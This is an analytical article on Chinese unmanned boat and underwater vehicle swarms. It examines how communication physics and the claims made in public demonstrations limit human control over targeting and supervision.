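# Unmanned Boat and Underwater Vehicle Swarms in China, and the Human Role in Them

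## What a vessel swarm is and how the sea limits human control

A vessel swarm is a group of crewless boats or underwater vehicles that adjust to one another while carrying out a shared task. Navies want swarms for patrol, reconnaissance, mine clearance and hunting submarines, and oceanographers want them for measuring large stretches of sea at once. In China, the company Yunzhou Tech showed a formation of 56 boats in 2018, and a pool test in August 2026 used 116 underwater vehicles. Some Chinese designs carry weapons, so it matters which decisions people keep and which they hand to software. That division depends partly on policy and partly on physics, because a person can only judge the information that a radio or sound link delivers in time.

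### Vehicles, formations and swarms

An unmanned surface vessel (USV) is a boat with no crew aboard. A remote operator, its own software, or both may steer it. An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is any crewless submersible, including those an operator steers through a cable. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is a UUV that steers itself and has no cable.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University compiled a glossary with members from China's defence universities. The English edition, *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), defines a UUV as a vehicle that performs its tasks automatically, but the heading of the same entry in the Chinese edition, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), also covers remotely operated vehicles. Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in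 Warfare*, warn that writers on unmanned systems often conflate "automatic", "remote" and "autonomous". A person may still steer a boat remotely the whole time it is at sea without a crew.

A formation is a group that holds set relative positions, which it can do without any shared decision. Formations controlled in different ways can look the same from an overhead camera. *Development Status and Key Techniques for Cross-domain Swarm of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Yan and Guan, 2025) describes several ways to organise a formation. Under centralised control, a single unit collects the state of every vehicle, decides for all of them and sends out commands. This makes the group easy to monitor, but one breakdown can stop all of it. Under distributed control, each vehicle works from its own measurements and from what its neighbours send. Hierarchical control lies between these, with layers that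 run themselves and also exchange messages with the layers above and below. To keep their positions, vehicles may follow a leader, treat the whole group as one rigid body, or respond to artificial forces that pull them towards their places and push them away from obstacles.

The Chinese word for swarm, *jiqun* (集群), also translates as "cluster", so the word alone does not show whether a writer means a group under central control or one without it. One entry in the CISS glossary describes a *jiqun* of AI computers as a set of units under unified control, but defines swarm intelligence as the ability of many simple individuals to complete a task through simple cooperation, without central control. *Development and Key Technologies of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Qiu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports that early group trials in China and abroad were mostly pre-programmed formations with a fairly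 low level of intelligence. The number of vehicles in a display is therefore weak evidence of how the group makes decisions.

A cross-domain swarm combines aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. In Yan and Guan's account, the aircraft search widely and relay messages, the boats patrol and link air to water, and the underwater vehicles work at close range. A mothership is a larger vessel that carries, launches and recovers unmanned vehicles, and may direct them.

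In China, companies, state shipbuilders, universities and the navy all work in this field. Yunzhou, based in Zhuhai, and the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC) both build USVs, including CSSC's armed JARI-USV. Yan, Zhang and Xu (2026) write in *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* that state research institutes lead the work on underwater vehicles, in close collaboration with strong universities. They name CSSC's institutes, the Shenyang Institute of Automation, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and their own Harbin Engineering University. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Prospects of Networking Technologies for Autonomous Undersea Vehicles*, also list Tianjin and Zhejiang universities among those that have run group trials. The PLA Navy, the naval branch of China's armed forces,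 has its own researchers, including Qiu at the Naval Research Institute and Ma, Guo and colleagues at the Navy Submarine Academy in Qingdao, who wrote *Demand and Method Discussions for Intelligent Decisions of Torpedo Attacking* (2023).

### Four human functions, and the loop

People can control such a group by setting its task, approving the use of force, supervising the mission while it runs, and stopping or recalling the vehicles. The CISS glossary similarly defines controllability as people's ability to direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what a system does, and it has separate entries for authorising an operation and ending a task.

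These functions make very different demands on a communication link. An operator can set the task in harbour, over a cable. Stopping a vehicle takes a very short message, but the vehicle's receiver must be on. Supervision needs regular reports. Approving force is the most demanding, because a person has to receive evidence and send back an answer at a time determined by the target's movements.

A common vocabulary classifies weapons by a person's role in the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human *on* the loop can watch and veto. A human *out of* the loop has no part once the mission starts. These definitions are not settled. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British guidance page, reports that the phrase appears in neither British nor American formal doctrine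 and takes it to mean human input at every stage. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses it more narrowly, for a person's approval of every lethal engagement, and argues that the war in Ukraine has in effect ended that requirement.

The Chinese term is 人在回路 (*ren zai huilu*), literally "person in the loop". Ma and colleagues add one character to distinguish 人在回路中 (in the loop) from 人在回路上 (on the loop), and apply both to the launch of a UUV's weapons. In the semi-autonomous mode, which they label "in the loop", the commander can intervene in the launch as circumstances require. In the autonomous mode, "on the loop", the equipment launches the weapons by itself and the commander only monitors. This pair is weaker than the English one, because the commander "in the loop" can veto a launch but nothing in Ma and colleagues' wording requires the launch to wait for approval.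 "Human in the loop" in a Chinese naval text may therefore mean less human control than the translation suggests, and it is worth checking each time whether a launch needs approval or proceeds unless somebody objects.

### On the surface: radio and satellites

A boat can use radio and satellites, so a person can in principle watch it all the time. Direct radio at the frequencies that carry video fades out not far past the visible horizon. For antennas at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, the usual engineering approximation for the range in kilometres is

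d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where the factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. Take a boat with its antenna 4 metres above the water and a shore station with a 25-metre mast. The range is 4.12 × (2 + 5), or about 29 kilometres. Two such boats lose each other at about 16 kilometres. An aircraft at 400 metres would stretch the boat's link to about 91 kilometres, which explains the appeal of aircraft as relays.

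The formula gives a maximum range, and the range in practice is shorter. Qiu and colleagues point out that a small boat's limited antenna reduces the range in rough seas, and that a network becomes much harder to run when it has many boats spread far apart. They also want protection against strong electromagnetic interference, which in a war would include deliberate jamming.

Satellite links reach beyond the horizon, but they also have limits. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Research status and prospects of satellite-shore-based integrated network technology for remotely-controlled ships*, find that current networks do not fully meet remotely controlled ships' needs for coverage, bandwidth and low delay, whether in port, in the deep ocean or near the poles. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Unmanned Cluster Combat Supported by Satellite Internet*, argue that communications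 greatly restrict what cross-domain swarms can do in combat, and propose satellite internet as the solution. *Cooperative control and game technology of multiple unmanned surface vehicles*, a Chinese review of boat swarms, also lists communication among the unsolved problems.

Despite these limits, it is still physically possible to keep a USV under human judgment. While its satellite link works, the boat can send a picture ashore and get an answer soon after. It acts with nobody watching only if the link has failed, an adversary is jamming it, the boat is keeping radio silence, or its designers decided to leave the person out.

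### Under water: sound

Seawater absorbs radio waves. Very-low-frequency signals penetrate only about 10 to 20 metres, according to Yan and Guan. Lower frequencies reach a few hundred metres down, but the lowest need enormous antennas and carry only a few bits per minute (Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*). Light can carry over a gigabit per second across 100 metres in the best conditions, but in typical ocean water it may reach only 10 or 20 metres. Underwater communication over longer distances therefore relies on sound.

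Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, some five orders of magnitude slower than radio. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) gives this as one reason why ordinary radio methods need heavy modification before they work at sea. The delay is about 0.67 seconds per kilometre, so an operator cannot steer a distant submerged vehicle by joystick over an acoustic link. Yan and Guan note that the delay varies with the water's temperature and salinity and that signal processing lengthens it. They are concerned with formation-keeping, in which each vehicle steers by its neighbours' last reported positions. *海洋无人航行器异构编队控制技术* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of mixed formations, therefore calls for future work to design communication and control together. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes that the delay also complicates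 feedback, retransmission and closed-loop control.

The amount of data is a separate matter. Shannon's formula gives the theoretical ceiling:

R = B × log₂(1 + γ)

Here R is the rate in bits per second, B the bandwidth and γ the signal-to-noise ratio. Water absorbs high frequencies far more strongly than low ones, so a long link has to use low frequencies, where there is little bandwidth. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives rates of hundreds of kilobits per second over tens to hundreds of metres, kilobits per second over a few kilometres, and only tens to hundreds of bits per second at the lowest frequencies. Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *NemeSys*, put the typical acoustic link below 10 kilobits per second. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) gives a maximum range of about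 20 kilometres. Low-frequency sound can travel thousands of kilometres along a channel in the deep ocean, but Yan and Guan consider engineering use of that channel very immature.

The rate also varies, so a rate achieved in one stretch of water is a poor guide to the rate in another. Omeke and colleagues describe shallow water in which echoes from the surface and the bottom arrive more than 100 milliseconds after the signal, the vehicle's own motion shifts the frequency, and ships, breaking waves and snapping shrimp add noise. According to the *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* paper, test data are so hard to collect that creative research is limited to a few privileged groups.

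The usual ways around these limits are to place a relay at the surface or to move the vehicles. A boat or buoy overhead can pass messages between acoustic and radio links, though Yan and Guan caution that a relay is exposed at the surface and adds delay. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) reports a trial in which vehicles detected that they had lost the acoustic link and repositioned themselves to restore it, which kept people in touch without anyone having to decide on the move. Vehicles can also surface to communicate. Ma and colleagues envisage UUVs that lie in wait near channels enemy submarines are likely to use, cruise slowly at depth, and surface periodically to fix their position, send information and receive orders. These vehicles may have no contact at all between surfacings.

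### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not taken from any particular Chinese vehicle. A UUV is 20 kilometres from its mothership. It has detected a ship moving at 15 knots (7.7 metres per second), and a person on the mothership must decide whether the ship is a lawful target.

| What takes the time | Time | Distance the ship moves |
|---|---|---|
| One question and one answer by sound | 27 seconds | 200 metres |
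| A 100-kilobyte picture at 10 kilobits per second | 80 seconds | 600 metres |
| The same picture at 1 kilobit per second | 13 minutes 20 seconds | 6 kilometres |
| The same picture at 100 bits per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 62 kilometres |
| A gap of 12 hours between contacts | 12 hours | 180 nautical miles (333 kilometres) |

The picture contains 800,000 bits, hence 800 seconds at 1 kilobit per second. For a 20-kilometre link that rate is, if anything, generous.

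A 27-second exchange by sound does little harm to the person's judgment. The UUV's own sensors can follow the ship for the 200 metres it travels in that time, and the answer to "is that a warship?" is as good at the end as at the start. A 13-minute delay is awkward because the vehicle has to track the ship and maintain the link for that long. A 12-hour gap is 1,600 times as long as the exchange by sound. By then the ship may be anywhere in a circle of about 350,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Germany, and any approval arrives after it has gone. Scarce contact and low data rates therefore limit human judgment far more than the travel time of sound does. Travel time rules out steering by hand and slows anything that needs a reaction in seconds, but designers would give those tasks to software even over a good link.

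An order to a vehicle also takes far less data than a picture sent back. Abdullah and colleagues fit a complete new order, such as "search in a spiral" with a speed, a depth and a radius, into a packet of 100 bits including error correction. They designed the packet for a short-range magnetic method called magnetoelectric signalling, but the 1-kilobit-per-second acoustic link could send it in a tenth of a second. The picture is 8,000 times as large. So a person may be able to recall a vehicle over a link that is far too slow to show them what it has found.

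Software aboard the UUV could reduce the data sent by classifying the ship itself and transmitting only a label, a bearing and a degree of confidence, which would fit in a few dozen bytes. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* recommends this general approach, which puts the relevance of data ahead of its volume, and describes it as a framework for making decisions as well as a way to compress data. But if the person sees only the label, the software has already done most of the judging. Such a system would still count as having a human in the loop because a person approves the strike, but that person would have no independent way to notice that the label is wrong.

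### What long missions add

Yan and colleagues write that a central aim of work on large UUVs is underwater missions that last for months. Longer missions make each of these problems worse, and orders become outdated. A ceasefire may begin or neutral ships may start using the area while the vehicle is submerged, and it will follow its last instructions until the next contact. Abdullah and colleagues observe that existing AUVs mostly run pre-programmed missions, and they argue that people need to change orders midway because the vehicle does not understand context. Their examples are modest, such as redirecting an inspection towards newly discovered damage or varying a surveillance route to make it less predictable. If a new order reaches only six vehicles in a swarm of ten, the swarm is following two sets of instructions, and its members may have no quick way to find out.

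Vehicles can also fail without anyone seeing it. Yan and colleagues warn that a single leaking valve, drifting sensor or software fault can end a mission, and they put the necessary mean time between failures at tens of thousands of hours, perhaps a hundred thousand. Even at 20,000 hours, a rough calculation with a constant failure rate gives one vehicle about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 90 days without a failure, and ten such vehicles only about a 34 per cent chance of all doing so. People ashore learn of a breakdown from a missed contact, if they learn of it at all, and a missed contact could also mean noise, jamming or a vehicle staying down because a ship is near.

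Some faults do not interrupt communication. Satellite positioning does not work under water, so a vehicle relies on inertial navigation, whose error grows with time. It could cross a boundary it was ordered to stay within while its log still shows it inside, and correcting its position can make it easier to detect. The communication link may also degrade. Omeke and colleagues report that marine growth starts to build up on exposed surfaces within days, and that it can cover the acoustic transducers and disable sensors altogether within months.

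Communication also uses energy. According to Omeke and colleagues, an acoustic modem draws 10 to 100 watts while sending and several watts while only receiving, so sending the picture in the worked example would use between 2 and 22 watt-hours. The small research vehicle that Abdullah and colleagues built has a battery of about 148 watt-hours. One picture could use up to 15 per cent of that, and a 3-watt receiver left on would empty the battery in about two days with the motors off. A large UUV carries far more energy, so one picture would make little difference, but over months even a receiver leaves less energy for propulsion and sensors. Designers can save power by switching the receiver on only at set times, but an order to stop cannot get through while it is off. Somebody therefore has to decide before launch whether a vehicle that receives no signal will carry on, wait or return.

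## Public demonstrations of boat swarms

Radio can reach a boat on the surface almost all the time, so operators can monitor a boat swarm and intervene. It is much harder to establish whether they did so in the four best-known Chinese demonstrations: a light show in February 2018, a 56-boat test announced that May, a six-boat interception video from 2021, and a patrol exercise that state television showed in March 2026. All four used boats made by Yunzhou Tech, and nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from the company or state media.

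### Yunzhou Tech and the gala of February 2018

Yunzhou, also known as Oceanalpha, had worked on boat swarms for more than a year before the light show that made them famous, with some of that work intended for military use. The company grew out of a small boat for monitoring water quality, which Zhang Yunfei and fellow students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology began working on in 2008, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2018). Zhang founded the company in Zhuhai in 2010. From 2014 it also took part in more than ten state research projects and built military prototypes, including a "high-speed cooperative" boat for the navy. Huanqiu dates both its first multi-boat drill and its first exercise against an opposing side to 2016. Yunzhou unveiled an armed boat in July 2017, according to The Defense Post's *China releases video of 56-boat drone swarm near Hong Kong*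 (2018).

On 15 February 2018, a 7.5-metre unmanned boat led eighty brightly lit 1.6-metre ones through the arches of the new Hong Kong–Zhuhai–Macao Bridge. The display was part of the Spring Festival Gala, the variety programme that Chinese state television broadcasts on Lunar New Year's Eve. The boats formed an arrow and then the characters 启航 ("set sail"), according to Ocean News' *Oceanalpha Celebrated the Chinese New Year with an Amazing USV Show* (2018). China Daily (2018) carried a press release from Zhuhai that names Yunzhou as the builder. The technical details in Ocean News also seem to come from the company.

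Those details are fairly specific. Each boat found its position by satellite, with help from inertial sensors and from a correction method called RTK, which uses a fixed reference station to bring the error down to centimetres. The boats followed a "virtual leader", a point that exists only in software and moves along a planned path. In the simplest version of this method, boat *i* steers for the position

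pᵢ(t) = p₀(t) + R(t) dᵢ

where p₀ is the position of the virtual leader at time t, dᵢ is the boat's place in the formation relative to that point, and R is a rotation that turns the whole figure to face the way it is travelling. To change from an arrow to a Chinese character, the software replaces one list of places with another. A boat that has the path, the lists and an accurate clock can do all this without hearing from any other boat. Yunzhou also claimed automatic collision avoidance, for which a boat does need to know where its neighbours are.

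The team prepared for two months and built nearly a hundred boats. The show was choreographed, so people had almost certainly fixed the shapes, path and timing in advance, though neither Ocean News nor Huanqiu mentions how many operators stood by during it. Film of the show is good evidence that 81 boats could hold accurate positions close together, but it cannot show whether any boat adjusted to another. Huanqiu conceded that the gala formation was partly a performance and presented the company's next outing as the real test.

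### Fifty-six boats off the Wanshan islands

Zhao's *Oceanalph puts on tech demo* (30 May 2018) reported that Yunzhou had recently tested 56 miniature boats near the Wanshan islands, south of Hong Kong. The company released a video and a statement but no date for the test. Zhao's *Unmanned vessels alter sea battles* (2018), published a few days later, gives the likely location as the Wanshan Marine Test Field, a 771.6-square-kilometre site then under construction. Yunzhou and the China Classification Society, which certifies ships, were both investors in the field. By December the society had certified it for testing remote control, obstacle avoidance and coordinated control, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *World's Largest Marine Unmanned Systems Test Site Opened* (2018). Neither of Zhao's articles mentions an independent observer at the 56-boat test.

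In the video, the boats race about in groups, spell out *junmin* (军民, "military and civilian") and form the outline of an aircraft carrier. A larger boat then drives down the "runway". Atherton (2018), in *See China's massive robot boat swarm in action*, assumed that this boat had a crew and imagined one fast boat directing dozens of uncrewed ones. The Defense Post identified it from the same sequence as an unmanned L30, a Yunzhou patrol model. Even if that identification is correct, the boat may have had a crew, because Yunzhou's later description of the L30 lists both crewed and uncrewed driving modes. The video does not establish whether anyone was aboard the larger boat, and it cannot show which computer was choosing the other boats' courses.

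Huanqiu reports that Yunzhou said it had tested rapid assembly, keeping and changing formation, avoiding obstacles together, assigning tasks dynamically and tolerating faults. These are real engineering problems, and a film is better evidence for some of these functions than for others.

To form up, scattered boats must each be assigned a place and reach it without getting in each other's way. There are about 7 × 10⁷⁴ ways to assign 56 boats to 56 places, but standard algorithms find the one with the shortest total distance in a fraction of a second. A laptop ashore can run the algorithm and radio each boat its place, or the boats can divide the places among themselves by exchanging bids. The two methods look the same from above, so the film doesn't reveal which was used, but it does show that the boats reached their places and then kept their positions.

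Changing formation raises the same difficulty, and the wording is also ambiguous. Huanqiu's phrase, 队形自主变换 ("autonomous change of formation"), could mean that the boats chose the new shape or only that they worked out their own routes to it. Only the second reading is plausible for the shapes in the video, because they included a slogan about military and civilian cooperation, which a person would have had to choose.

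A film could show obstacle avoidance more persuasively than any other function, since a reaction to something unexpected is hard to script. A boat has to steer around the object, and its neighbours then have to make room. But viewers need to know that nobody gave the boats the object's position beforehand, which may be why The Defense Post put "obstacles" in quotation marks. Three years later, the company's list of what the test had verified included "conflict resolution algorithms within the cluster", which probably refers to boats avoiding one another.

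Dynamic task assignment means that the software reassigns tasks among the boats as the situation changes. If one boat goes to inspect a contact, others may spread out to cover the gap. This matters most for the human role, because on an armed boat one of the tasks could be an attack. Zhao's first article mentions "a task assignment mechanism" without describing any of the tasks. Video would show a boat leaving the group, but not why that boat was chosen or whether a person had confirmed the choice.

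A fault-tolerant swarm carries on when a boat, a sensor or a link fails. Large groups need this because faults become more likely as boats are added. If each boat had a 99 per cent chance of getting through a run without trouble, all 56 would do so only about 57 per cent of the time. The obvious demonstration is to switch off a boat on camera and let the others close the gap, but neither Atherton nor The Defense Post describes one. Switching off the control station would also be a useful test, because a swarm that survives the loss of a boat may still stop when it loses the computer that commands it. Logs of the messages between boats and shore would resolve most of these questions, but the company's statement and video do not include them.

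### The claimed record and Li Jie's mothership

China Daily's *Drone boats perform as fleet amid Wanshan islands* (2018) presented the 56-boat test as a record and stated that the United States had held the previous one with 40 boats, but did not say when or where. Other accounts give smaller numbers. Huanqiu reported a US Navy exercise with 13 boats in 2014, and quoted Zhang, Yunzhou's founder, calling 13 the largest publicly known number in military use. Atherton counted only four boats in the Navy's 2014 swarm. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Firm Develops Swarming Drones to "Besiege and Expel" Vessels* (2021) describes a programme, running since at least 2014, in which one operator controlled five boats. These accounts may cover different trials, or some may count only the boats that steered themselves. The test used more boats than any of these figures, but Yunzhou itself had used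 81 at the gala three months before, so the test was a record only if the gala is excluded.

Comparing boat numbers also leaves out the boats' purpose. Atherton points out that the American boats carried arms from the start, while Yunzhou's 56 were unarmed miniatures. Yunzhou nevertheless said that its "shark-pack tactic" would overwhelm an enemy at sea. *China's 'Shark Swarm' Tactics Could Be Used to Counter US Warships* (Duy Son, 2018) quotes the company as adding that research institutes would jointly develop a fleet for reconnaissance, command and combat.

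Li Jie, a naval commentator in Beijing, told the newspaper Global Times, "A mothership will control the swarm in combat" (Barnes, 2018, *China tests army of tiny drone ships that can 'shark swarm' enemies*). Duy Son's version adds that the advantage of numbers would let the swarm finish its mission even after losing some boats. Li was describing a future armed swarm, and neither article suggests that he knew how Yunzhou had controlled its 56 boats. His remark implies that a crewed or at least commanding ship would be within reach, but it leaves open whether the people aboard would pick each target or just send the swarm off in a direction.

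The two parts of Li's statement are in some tension. A large swarm can withstand the loss of individual boats, but if the boats depend on the mothership for every decision, an enemy can attack the ship or its radio link instead. The swarm would have the resilience Li described only if the boats could operate for a while without the mothership. Someone would then have to decide beforehand what they may do during that time.

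### The six-boat video of 2021

In late November 2021 Yunzhou published a video of six high-speed boats intercepting another vessel. *Unmanned high-speed vessel achieves breakthrough in dynamic cooperative confrontation technology* (Global Times, 2021) gives the location only as "Chinese sea territory". The boats patrol, share what their sensors detect, chase an unknown target, collect evidence, cut the target off and drive it away. According to the newspaper, the swarms "can make decisions completely on their own" throughout.

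Taken literally, that statement contradicts Li Jie, because his mothership would have nothing left to control. Both statements could be true if they concern different decisions. A person on a mothership might choose the area and say which vessels to stop, and the boats would then work out who blocks which side. "Completely" would then cover only the manoeuvring. Yunzhou seems to have seen no conflict, since its general manager, Cheng Liang, announced in the same article a mothership for coordinating aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles, which became the *Zhu Hai Yun*. This reading is charitable, though, because the newspaper did not limit its claim to manoeuvring. As printed, the sentence would also cover deciding that a vessel is an intruder and deciding to expel it.

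The word "can" describes an ability, and a company may well demonstrate boats that are able to run unattended while an engineer sits nearby with a stop button. Global Times did not report whether anyone supervised the six boats or could stop them. A film of an interception would show coordinated movement against a moving target, which is harder than forming the outline of a carrier because nobody can compute all the tracks weeks ahead. It would not show what instructions the boats had before they left or who had designated the vessel as the target.

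Experts the newspaper consulted were more cautious than its summary. They said that fast unmanned boats had difficulty keeping to a route, maintaining accuracy and staying stable in high seas and highly dynamic combat, and that cooperative confrontation still involved many unknown technical difficulties. The Maritime Executive described the confrontation mode as still under development, and noted that a programme at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory had run six autonomous boats together at up to 35 knots in 2017. The Chinese review *Cooperative control and game technology of multiple unmanned surface vehicles* treats interception and encirclement as typical swarm tasks, but counts distributed control among the technologies that face many challenges. This evidence is consistent with the company having a working demonstration in 2021 that needed much more development before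 anyone could rely on it.

### The L30 exercise of March 2026

A report on the defence channel of China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, shows a patrol formation of L30 boats off Zhuhai. The website Huanqiu published the text of the report on 25 March 2026. The report dates the scene only to "a few days ago" (日前) and does not give the number of boats.

The L30 is 7.5 metres long, and CCTV reported a top speed of 35 knots and a range of over 300 nautical miles. Unmanned Systems Technology's *OceanAlpha L30 Maritime Patrol USV* gives the same speed but a range of 220 nautical miles and an aluminium alloy hull. The L30 that Yunzhou promoted in 2019 had a plastic hull and could reach 46 knots, according to Naval News' *IMDEX 2019* (2019), so the name evidently covers more than one build. That earlier version also came with a remote-controlled weapon station. CCTV mentioned no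 weapon, and the only force it described was ramming.

According to CCTV, the boats travelled by themselves to their area along a route that the Zhuhai police's water command centre had planned. There they stopped and scanned the surroundings with radar and cameras. When a vessel intruded, artificial intelligence in "the command system" quickly generated a plan, and the boats blocked the vessel from several directions until it stopped. Deng Ke, of a Guangdong research centre for autonomous boats, said that once the command terminal sends an instruction, the formation changes shape by itself and works out the best route for each boat. He also said that each boat could perceive and "think", breaking a large task into smaller ones.

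Many English readers will know of the exercise from Army Recognition's *China tests first autonomous maritime drone swarm* (2026), which concludes that people authorise the mission but need not control each manoeuvre. This broadly fits Deng's explanation, but the wording is the analyst's, not CCTV's. Other parts of the article go further than the Chinese text. It dates the exercise to 25 March, the day of publication. It describes decentralised decisions and "limited operator input after mission initiation", whereas CCTV said that a command system did the planning and mentioned a further order partway through. It also says that the software determines whether an intervention is required, which CCTV did not address. Army Recognition adds its own suggestion that the swarm might be useful in a war with the United States.

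Army Recognition appears to have misread the Chinese text on one point. It presents a low radar and infrared signature as a strength of the L30, whereas the Chinese text says that small unmanned boats in general are hard for ordinary defences to detect and stop, and presents the L30 formation as a defence against them. The next passage, on encirclement and ramming, concerns an encounter between small boats of similar size. CCTV may therefore have meant ramming an unmanned boat, which is a very different decision from ramming a crewed one. The text does not make that distinction or say whether anyone was aboard the vessel in the exercise.

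The table shows the interception step by step. It combines two passages because CCTV mentioned the order to encircle in a general description of what the boats can do, not in its account of the filmed interception.

| Step | What CCTV reported | What a person could do | Did CCTV report a person doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The police command centre planned the route | Choose the area and set limits | Yes, in effect, since the centre is a police body |
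| Transit | The boats went to the area by themselves | Change the route or recall them | No |
| Watch | The boats stopped and scanned with radar and cameras | Look at the pictures | No |
| Identification | A vessel counted as an intruder, for unstated reasons | Check what it is and hail it | No |
| Response plan | AI in the command system generated a plan | Approve, change or reject it | No |
| Order | The group can encircle a target "after receiving an order" | Give or withhold the order | CCTV mentioned an order but not who gives it |
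| Encirclement | The swarm's control system places the boats automatically | Watch and call it off | No |
| Ramming | Possible "if necessary", with no report that it happened | Approve or forbid it | No |
| Release | Nothing | Let the vessel go and bring the boats home | No |

The order is the most informative entry and also the most ambiguous. If an officer gives it after looking at the camera picture, a person approves the use of the boats against a particular vessel. If the command system issues it as soon as the plan is ready, one piece of software is instructing another. The Chinese phrase (获得指令后, "after receiving the order") has no subject and fits both readings. The police setting makes a human order more likely, but this is an inference. CCTV also did not explain whether one order covers both the encirclement and the ramming, or whether ramming needs a new approval.

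A person could physically have intervened at every step. The L30 is 4.2 metres high, according to Naval News, so the earlier estimate of about 29 kilometres for a boat's radio link to the shore roughly applies, which is enough for a drill close to the coast. There is also enough time for most of these decisions. Suppose a boat detects an intruder 5 kilometres away and the two head straight for each other at 35 and 30 knots. They meet after about two and a half minutes, which is long enough for an officer to look at a picture and answer yes or no. Calling off a ramming is harder because the boats cover the last 200 metres in six seconds, so the officer has to give the order before then.

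Other swarms, and an earlier interception by Yunzhou, preceded the six-boat video, which Army Recognition's headline calls China's first autonomous maritime drone swarm. Besides the drills of 2016 and the two events of 2018, there was a police exercise at the port of Lianyungang on 11 September 2018, three years before the video. Unmanned Systems Technology's *USV Demonstrates Anti-Smuggling Capabilities* (2018) describes how an L30 and another Yunzhou model, the M75, surrounded a speedboat with "smugglers" aboard and told them to surrender. The M75 gave chase "as commanded". NauticExpo's *Unmanned boats assist international police to strike smuggling* adds that crewed police speedboats joined the siege and that security officials from 29 countries were in the audience.

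CCTV's own headline is more modest, announcing only the first *disclosure* (首次披露) of an unmanned formation carrying out an area-guard drill under realistic conditions. That may well be right, and it doesn't rule out earlier drills that nobody publicised. In the 2026 drill, the boats worked from a police plan and combined patrol, watch and interception in one sequence, which seems to be new. *50噸級無人艇「瑤光」號亮相珠海 最高航速50節、續航5000海里* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that the company's 20-metre, 50-ton boat *Yaoguang* patrolled the waters around the Zhuhai air show in December 2026. That was actual security work, but with a single boat and at a trade fair where the maker was exhibiting it.

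### What a demonstration leaves out

Jamming is the most important omission, because it would be the best test of autonomy. Atherton noted in 2018 that the network connecting such a swarm might have a short range and be open to electronic attack. The gala boats depended on satellite signals and on corrections from a reference station, and a jammer could interfere with both. If six boats kept surrounding a target after somebody cut their link to the shore, that would be strong evidence that the decisions were being made on board. Such a test would also show what the boats do when nobody can stop them. Neither Global Times nor CCTV reported one.

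The public demonstrations have taken place in fairly calm seas. Huanqiu reported sea state 3 at the gala (waves of roughly 0.5 to 1.25 metres), while Ocean News mentioned only wind and "rippled waves". The L30 can cope with sea state 4, or waves of up to 2.5 metres, according to a Global Times report that Seawaves republished as *Propaganda announcement*. Staying afloat and under way in such waves is easier than chasing another vessel through them as a group. A 7.5-metre boat pitches hard, which disturbs its cameras and radar, and the boats need more room between them because none can hold its course exactly.

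The targets have also been cooperative. Whoever plays the smuggler in an exercise knows roughly what will happen and doesn't want to get hurt. A real intruder might turn towards the boats, hide among fishing vessels or shoot. Small attack boats are also very hard to detect. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Insights from Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations* gives the radar cross-section of Ukraine's Magura V5 as 0.01 square metres, about that of a small bird. CCTV claims that the L30 can quickly detect and lock on to boats of similar size, but the exercise as reported does not show that it can do so with a target this hard to detect. An exercise with only one vessel to find also doesn't test whether the software or the officer can tell an intruder from an innocent vessel. A fisherman with a broken engine and no radio may behave much like an intruder who ignores warnings.

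A company that films its own trials can choose which ones to publish, so one successful run is very weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed nine times out of ten would still produce a successful run eventually. A team would need 30 consecutive successes, with no trials left out, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 10 per cent. Neither the statements on the 56-boat test nor the 2021 report gives the number of attempts.

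Operator workload is also missing, though it bears most directly on whether supervision is meaningful. Atherton suspected that one person might not be able to make full use of so many boats, and saw autonomy as the remedy. Autonomy relieves the operator of steering, but a supervisor still has to watch the boats to notice mistakes. Suppose a supervisor spends ten seconds on each boat in turn. Checking six boats takes a minute, during which an L30 at full speed covers about a kilometre. Checking 56 takes more than nine minutes, in which the same boat could travel 10 kilometres. In practice the software would have to pick out which boats need attention, and the supervisor would then mainly see problems the software had detected. The company could have answered part of this by stating how many people ran each event, but no number appears in Zhao's articles on the 56 boats, Global Times' report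 on the six, or CCTV's coverage of the L30s.

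## Simulations and control research on surface and mixed swarms

Chinese control engineers have published far more about how a boat swarm could make decisions than Yunzhou or state television has revealed about any actual demonstration. Their papers give equations, name algorithms and report success rates, though mostly from computer simulations. In this research, people mainly supply a task or a destination. Software divides the work, plots the routes and keeps the boats in position, and in some combat studies it also directs an attack.

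### Planning from the shore and from the boats

Yan and Guan distinguish two ways to plan a swarm's tasks. In "top-down" planning, a centre with a view of the whole operation assigns tasks to vehicles according to how each vehicle moves, task priority and the time available. The calculation is hard and slow because the vehicles depend on one another and some tasks have to wait for others. The centre also needs current information on where everything is.

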